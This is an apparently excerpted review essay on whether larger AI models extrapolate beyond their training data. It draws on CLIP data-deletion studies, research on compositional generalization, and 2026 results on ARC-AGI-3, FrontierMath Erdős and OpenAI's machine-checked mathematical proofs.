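Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tried to remove training images that resembled the test images. They used LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and measured similarity with features from an existing CLIP model. CLIP classified test sketches more accurately when its training data contained similar images, with 35% correct for sketches that had no close match and up to 69% for those with near-duplicates.

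For each test sketch, they then deleted every training image that was more similar to it than the closest image in ImageNet. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest got 44.8% of the sketches right, compared with 50.2% before the deletion. An ImageNet model would have scored only about 14%, based on its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The larger collection therefore still gave an advantage of about 30 points, even though its nearest images were no closer to the sketches than ImageNet's. This looks like strong evidence for the rule explanation.

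However, deleting the sketches most similar to a test sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats, cars and houses. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, returned to this problem with a classifier that separates photographs from renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They found that at least 6.4% of the images left after an even broader deletion, based on six test sets at once, were renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier had identified as photographs, and compared it with models of the same design trained on equally many images of other kinds:

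| Training images (57 million) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

With smaller training sets, down to 4 million images, the models trained only on photographs still consistently reached about 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on random samples, on most rendition tests. Training on fourteen times as many photographs didn't close the gap, but replacing some of the photographs with renditions did.

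Most of CLIP's success on renditions therefore came from having renditions in its training data. Photographs also helped, because models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The earlier deletion experiment still shows that models can extrapolate to new combinations when the training data cover both parts. For example, a model that has seen sketches of cats and photographs of dogs can often recognize a sketch of a dog, even if the closest sketches are missing from its data.

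### How often a concept appears in training

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) measures coverage by counting how often a concept, such as a type of object, appears in the data used to train models like CLIP. Accuracy on a concept rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of this count. If having ten times as many examples raises accuracy by ten points, a concept with 100 examples needs 900 more for the first ten points and another 9,000 for the next ten. Average accuracy is much lower on concepts that never appear in the data than on common ones.

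More training examples could explain why models steadily improve on rare concepts, even if they extrapolate no further than before. A dataset ten times larger, with the same mix of images, contains about ten times as many examples of each concept. A tester might mistake better coverage of a rare concept for success on an unfamiliar one. But the link between how common a concept is and how well models recognize it is only a correlation, and common concepts may also be easier to recognize for other reasons.

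### New combinations of familiar parts

Even the largest dataset can't contain every combination of familiar concepts, so combinations are a better test of whether models learn general rules. One measure for language models is the **compositionality gap**, which *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines as the share of examples where a model gets two separate steps right but the combined question wrong. For example, a model may correctly name a book's author and give that person's birth year when asked separately, yet give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born.

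Press and colleagues described this gap in GPT-3 models in 2022, using questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The later experiments also found it in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2. The coverage explanation fits these failures, because the separate facts often appear in text but their combination rarely does. But the number of layers may also matter, because a model that answers in one pass has to find the author early enough for later layers to look up the year.

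Redhardt, Akram and Schug (*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, 2025) tested whether networks can handle new combinations, using artificial tasks whose parts they knew exactly. Each task adds the weights of a few modules from a fixed set to form a small teacher network. A student network receives an input and a description of the task, and must reproduce the teacher's output. Choosing six modules from 32 gives 906,192 combinations. The researchers trained ordinary fully connected students on a fraction of the tasks and tested them on the others, holding out 99% or more in some experiments.

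The number of training tasks students needed to succeed on held-out tasks grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. With enough training tasks, larger students did consistently better on new combinations. This supports the rule explanation, since a larger network could have used its extra parameters to memorize the training tasks instead. With 16 modules and up to three per task, students accounted for essentially all the variation in the held-out outputs when a sentence described the task, and 97% when they had to infer the task from examples.

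Redhardt and colleagues suggest that size might help because representing the general solution takes a number of hidden units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorizing every combination takes exponentially many parameters. They proved that the compact solution exists, but not that SGD finds it.

Their students succeeded only if every module appeared in training. Generalization was noticeably worse when some modules were rare, but not when a few were much more common than the rest. The modules also had to be connected. If modules 1 to 8 appear only with one another, and modules 9 to 16 only with one another, the data don't determine how to combine module 1 with module 9. Redhardt and colleagues proved that different teachers can then produce identical training data, so no student of any size can reliably choose the right one.

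Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, reached a similar conclusion for images. They varied the amount of data, the diversity of concepts and the share of concept combinations that the training set covered. Diversity determined whether networks could handle new combinations, and more data without it was not enough. When the training set covered more combinations, networks learned to represent an image as a sum of parts, such as one vector for its colour and another for its shape.

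A small calculation shows why this representation is so efficient. If the vectors add exactly, a red square is represented by

red circle + blue square − blue circle.

Three combinations therefore determine the fourth. With ten colours and ten shapes, 19 suitably connected combinations determine the other 81. But if half the colours appear only with half the shapes, and the remaining colours only with the remaining shapes, we can't calculate any combination of a colour from one group and a shape from the other. Uselis and colleagues proved that networks with such additive representations can generalize perfectly from a few combinations. The pretrained models CLIP and DINO performed above chance but imperfectly on new combinations in their tests, which suggests these models have only partly learned this structure.

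*COGITAO* (2025) tested the suggestion of Redhardt and colleagues on visual reasoning tasks with new combinations of operations, and found no noticeable benefit from size. It enlarged two kinds of transformer from 1 million to 25 million parameters while keeping the training set at 100,000 examples. That set may have been too small or too narrow for greater size to help, since Redhardt and colleagues saw consistent gains only with sufficient data.

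How a model learns the task also matters, as it did for problems longer than those in training. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a study by Qiu and colleagues in which language models had to translate sentences with new combinations of words or structures into formal representations. With further training, larger models generally did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. Larger models did better when they learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller models with further training still beat them. Redhardt and colleagues also cite several studies in which larger models still had difficulty with new combinations.

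### Growing the model while the distance stays fixed

Few studies hold the distance between training and test data fixed while scaling. In the closest example from 2026, *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen generated about 7 million short arithmetic programs. A transformer received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a program that produced them. The researchers had the complete dataset, so they could calculate how far each test program was from the training programs in behaviour (the shape of its graph) and syntax (the structure of its code).

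They trained models on programs near the center of one of these spaces and tested them on programs further out. The models did as well on programs with unfamiliar behaviour as on familiar ones, with 13.1% of first attempts correct in both cases. Unfamiliar syntax lowered the success rate from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of about 30%. The models could produce unfamiliar behaviour from familiar code structures, but had more trouble producing unfamiliar structures.

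Voigt and colleagues then increased the number of layers while keeping the training set at 1 million programs. Success improved everywhere, including on new syntax, and multiplying the computing budget by a given factor raised success by a roughly constant amount. Coverage alone can't explain these gains, because the training data didn't change. However, the gap between familiar and new syntax widened as the models grew, so scale didn't help especially with unfamiliar structures. Extrapolation may not have become relatively worse, though. If success on familiar programs rises from 10% to 20% and success on new syntax stays 30% lower in relative terms, the gap doubles from 3 percentage points to 6.

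On the tests with a shifted mix of programs, models solved programs that were on average closer to the training data than those they failed on. Voigt and colleagues suggest that models mostly interpolate between known examples, and that high scores on popular programming tests may reflect training sets so large that almost every test problem closely resembles a training example. Their models offer only limited evidence on this because they were small and couldn't write out intermediate steps.

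A query's distance from the training data can also be a misleading guide to whether a model can answer it. One test in *Exactness at Inference* used queries governed by a repeating law, and the training data and the law together determined the answer to 56.3% of them. These queries were further from the nearest training example than the rest, at an average of 1.16 compared with 0.82. A model that has learned the law can answer them easily, while a closer query may be impossible to answer from the data. Experiments should therefore also control for whether the training data contain the parts needed for an answer.

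A more decisive experiment would train models of several sizes on several amounts of data, in every combination. One set of image models would be trained only on photographs, and another on the same number of images, including some renditions. The researchers would test all of them on renditions, compare models with equal accuracy on photographs, and repeat each run with different random starting weights. If larger models trained only on photographs did as well on renditions as those trained on both, this would support the rule explanation. If only adding renditions to the training data closed the gap, coverage would be the better explanation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied the data in this way but used one model design. Voigt and colleagues varied model size in the tests of new syntax but kept the amount of data fixed.

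### Why web-scale data make the test hard

Outside researchers can't run even part of this experiment on most leading language models, because developers don't release the training data. Voigt and colleagues cite work by Riddell and colleagues that found severe overlap between training data and two standard programming tests. Testing on problems published after a model's training avoids exact copies, but a new problem may still closely resemble an old one, and nobody can measure the resemblance without the data.

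Public data remove only part of the difficulty. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. Separating photographs from renditions was harder than deleting duplicates. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and set their classifiers to be right about 98% of the time. At that standard, about 64% of the web images remained ambiguous and had to be left out. Several test sets that researchers had used to measure performance on unfamiliar styles also contained at least 5% of images from the wrong category.

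For a language model, the equivalent experiment would remove every example of a particular kind of reasoning from training data of perhaps trillions of tokens. That would require reliably recognizing the reasoning whatever its subject or wording, which is much harder than telling a sketch from a photograph.

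## Results on problems made or chosen to be new

Researchers who can't inspect a model's training data can still test the model on problems whose answers shouldn't be in that data, either because the problems are secret or because nobody has solved them. Scores on such tests rose very quickly in 2026.

A problem can be new without requiring extrapolation, such as a new random setting of the switches in the light-bulb puzzle. We need to know how a problem differed from the training data before we can treat a success on it as evidence about extrapolation.

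### How each test tries to exclude familiar problems

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle tests for AI, relies on keeping problems secret. Each ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. ARC-AGI-3 tasks are small turn-based games without instructions, and the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. Some games are public, but the scores below come from unpublished ones.

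FrontierMath Tier 4, a test by the research organization Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems that specialists wrote for it. Epoch keeps nearly all of them unpublished. But the specialists know the answers, so existing methods must be enough to solve the problems.

Epoch's newer test uses problems that nobody had solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom maintains a catalogue of them. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes the benchmark. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

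It can be hard to establish that a problem is unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. Existing solutions are less likely to have been overlooked for the 68 selected problems, because mathematicians have paid them more attention.

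### How the scores rose

People can solve all of the games in ARC-AGI-3. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Astra's 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, software that connects every model to the test through the same simple interface. Between turns, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

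TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that ARC Prize had tested on the Standard harness. That comparison mixes the effects of a better model and a better memory. The effect of memory can be large. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how retaining reasoning and condensing histories tripled Sol's score.

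The adapter gives no hints about the games, so the 99.9% still measures success on games that ARC Prize kept secret. This result also suggests that poor memory, rather than the games' novelty, caused most of Astra's failures on the Standard harness. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% on the Standard harness when its reasoning effort was set to none.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for Astra in September 2026. Between the two scores, in June 2026, Epoch corrected many errors in the test and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, but the rise from two or three solved problems to 42 is far too large to be due to these corrections.

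The Erdős problems are much harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, in which five models had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and its whole run cost about $20,000. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none before their budgets ran out. The $300 limit capped the cost of each model's run at $20,400.

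Epoch also made extra attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. These don't count towards its score, but they solved three more problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

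Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so all three problems would have counted as failures under the standard budget. Epoch spent more than $220,000 on all attempts, including less than $6,000 on the successful ones.

A failure doesn't show that the model lacked the mathematical idea, because it also had to write the proof in Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

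Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, about one in eleven led to a published result.

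Some of the claims would be major discoveries if correct. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well efficient algorithms can approximate solutions to hard problems. It also lists a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about where a function related to the prime numbers equals zero.

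About 42% of the main results, including Erdős problems from Epoch's list, have a proof in Lean. The others depend on ordinary written proofs. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) marks which families of results in computer science, combinatorics and logic have Lean proofs. One day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The blogger thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

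Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement expresses the original problem. The accompanying paper may also contain a different argument from the Lean proof. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof didn't match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem.

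Outside mathematicians have assessed only part of the October release. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and considered seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, some perhaps serious, in the proofs without Lean versions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published in late November, quotes mostly general judgements like these and still puts the share with Lean proofs at about 42%.

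OpenAI later announced, on 26 October, a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is the first half of another famous problem. The proof has had the most detailed outside check of these results. Five external physicists whom OpenAI had asked to assess it accepted it on 10 November, after checking that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponds to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet released.

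### From a new problem to extrapolation

To infer extrapolation from a success of this kind, we need four premises:

1. The answer was not in the training data.
2. The answer is correct.
3. The problem differs from the training data in a way that makes it harder to solve.
4. The trained model overcame this difference, and tools or search could not have done so without it.

The first premise is well supported for the Erdős problems that Epoch's own runs solved. The models Epoch had tested by 29 October had no training data from after June 2026, and the first solutions appeared later. The premise is less well supported for Navier–Stokes. Mathematicians were already close to a solution, and two of them, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

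Lean supports the second premise, provided that the formal statement is right. In ARC-AGI-3, the game itself shows whether the player has won.

The third premise is the most contested. Solving a new problem may require only a new combination of known methods. The Yang–Mills proof, for example, builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

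But combining known methods can require extrapolation. If a proof has ten steps and each could use any of 100 standard techniques, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, far more than any training data could cover. A model that finds the right sequence has gone beyond its data in the same way as Redhardt and colleagues' networks, which succeeded on new combinations of familiar modules. This doesn't show that the model can invent a technique unlike any in its data. The second half of the Yang–Mills problem might be a better test of that, because Witten believes no comparable groundwork exists for it. He guesses a solution is still far off.

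Training can also make a test's format familiar to a model. A developer could build thousands of games like the public ones in ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them, which might bring the hidden games into the training distribution. Lean allows similar practice in mathematics because it can check any number of proofs automatically. *ARC Prize 2025*, a report on the previous year's competition, argued that leading models' reasoning was still limited by what their training covered.

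Practice with the format could explain why a model explores games efficiently or writes valid Lean code. But the model still has to find the rules of a hidden game or the answer to an unsolved problem. It may do so with strategies it has practised on similar cases.

The fourth premise raises the question of how much outside tools and computation at answer time contribute. In Epoch's test, the models could run code, use a computer algebra system and search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. They could also keep submitting proofs until Lean accepted one. Four models solved nothing with these tools and the same limits as Astra, which solved two problems. Astra solved those two in all ten of Epoch's attempts, so the difference probably wasn't luck. Tools and repeated guessing therefore weren't enough without a capable model.

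These successes depend on feedback. A player who has misunderstood a game can make a move and see what happens, and Lean rejects a faulty proof. The network that learned *x*² on an interval got no feedback outside that interval. So success on these tests is weak evidence about questions where the model can't check its answer.

### Whether scale made the difference

Even if all four premises hold, they don't show that greater size makes models extrapolate better. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so it differs from earlier models in much more than size.

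Very small networks can also do well on some of these tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes networks with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining that achieved competitive results. It identifies the main theme of the year's entries as refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to one task in response to feedback. Changing the method in this way can make up for a lack of parameters.

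Some apparent jumps in ability may also depend on which questions people ask the models. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of Astra solved ten open problems in August 2026, for a total of about $2,000 in tokens. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* cites a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later proved one of the same results in their ordinary chat interfaces. They had the advantage of knowing that the problem had a solution. But if they could have solved it before Astra did, solving it didn't require a new ability.

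The Erdős results are better evidence of a difference between models, because all five attempted the same problems under the same conditions. They show that Astra was better at this task, but not which of its improvements made it better.

### Which claims of a fixed limit survive

The machine-checked solutions show that language models can do more than repeat answers from their training data. They also give reason to doubt that earlier scores are permanent limits. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined many runs of models such as GPT-5 and o4-mini, which together had solved 57% of 290 problems. The estimate in its title applied only to the models of the time, and Astra's score on Tier 4 shows how quickly such an estimate can become outdated.

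ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote notes on objects and rules in a compact notation it made up during the games. This counts against the broadest claim by Rocha and colleagues, that a network generalizes outside its training distribution only when a person has built in the right structure.

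ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

The mathematical limits from earlier sections still stand, because Astra's scores don't test them. Those limits concern what a transformer can compute in a single pass, what training can learn from noisy averages, and whether an efficient algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem.

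Some limits rest on unproven assumptions, which a model could in principle help to disprove. Along with the Yang–Mills result, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a standard form of the satisfiability problem takes exponential time in the worst case. If the disproof is correct, lower bounds that assume the hypothesis will need a new basis. But a faster algorithm for satisfiability could still be far too slow to count as efficient, so NP-hard problems might remain out of reach.
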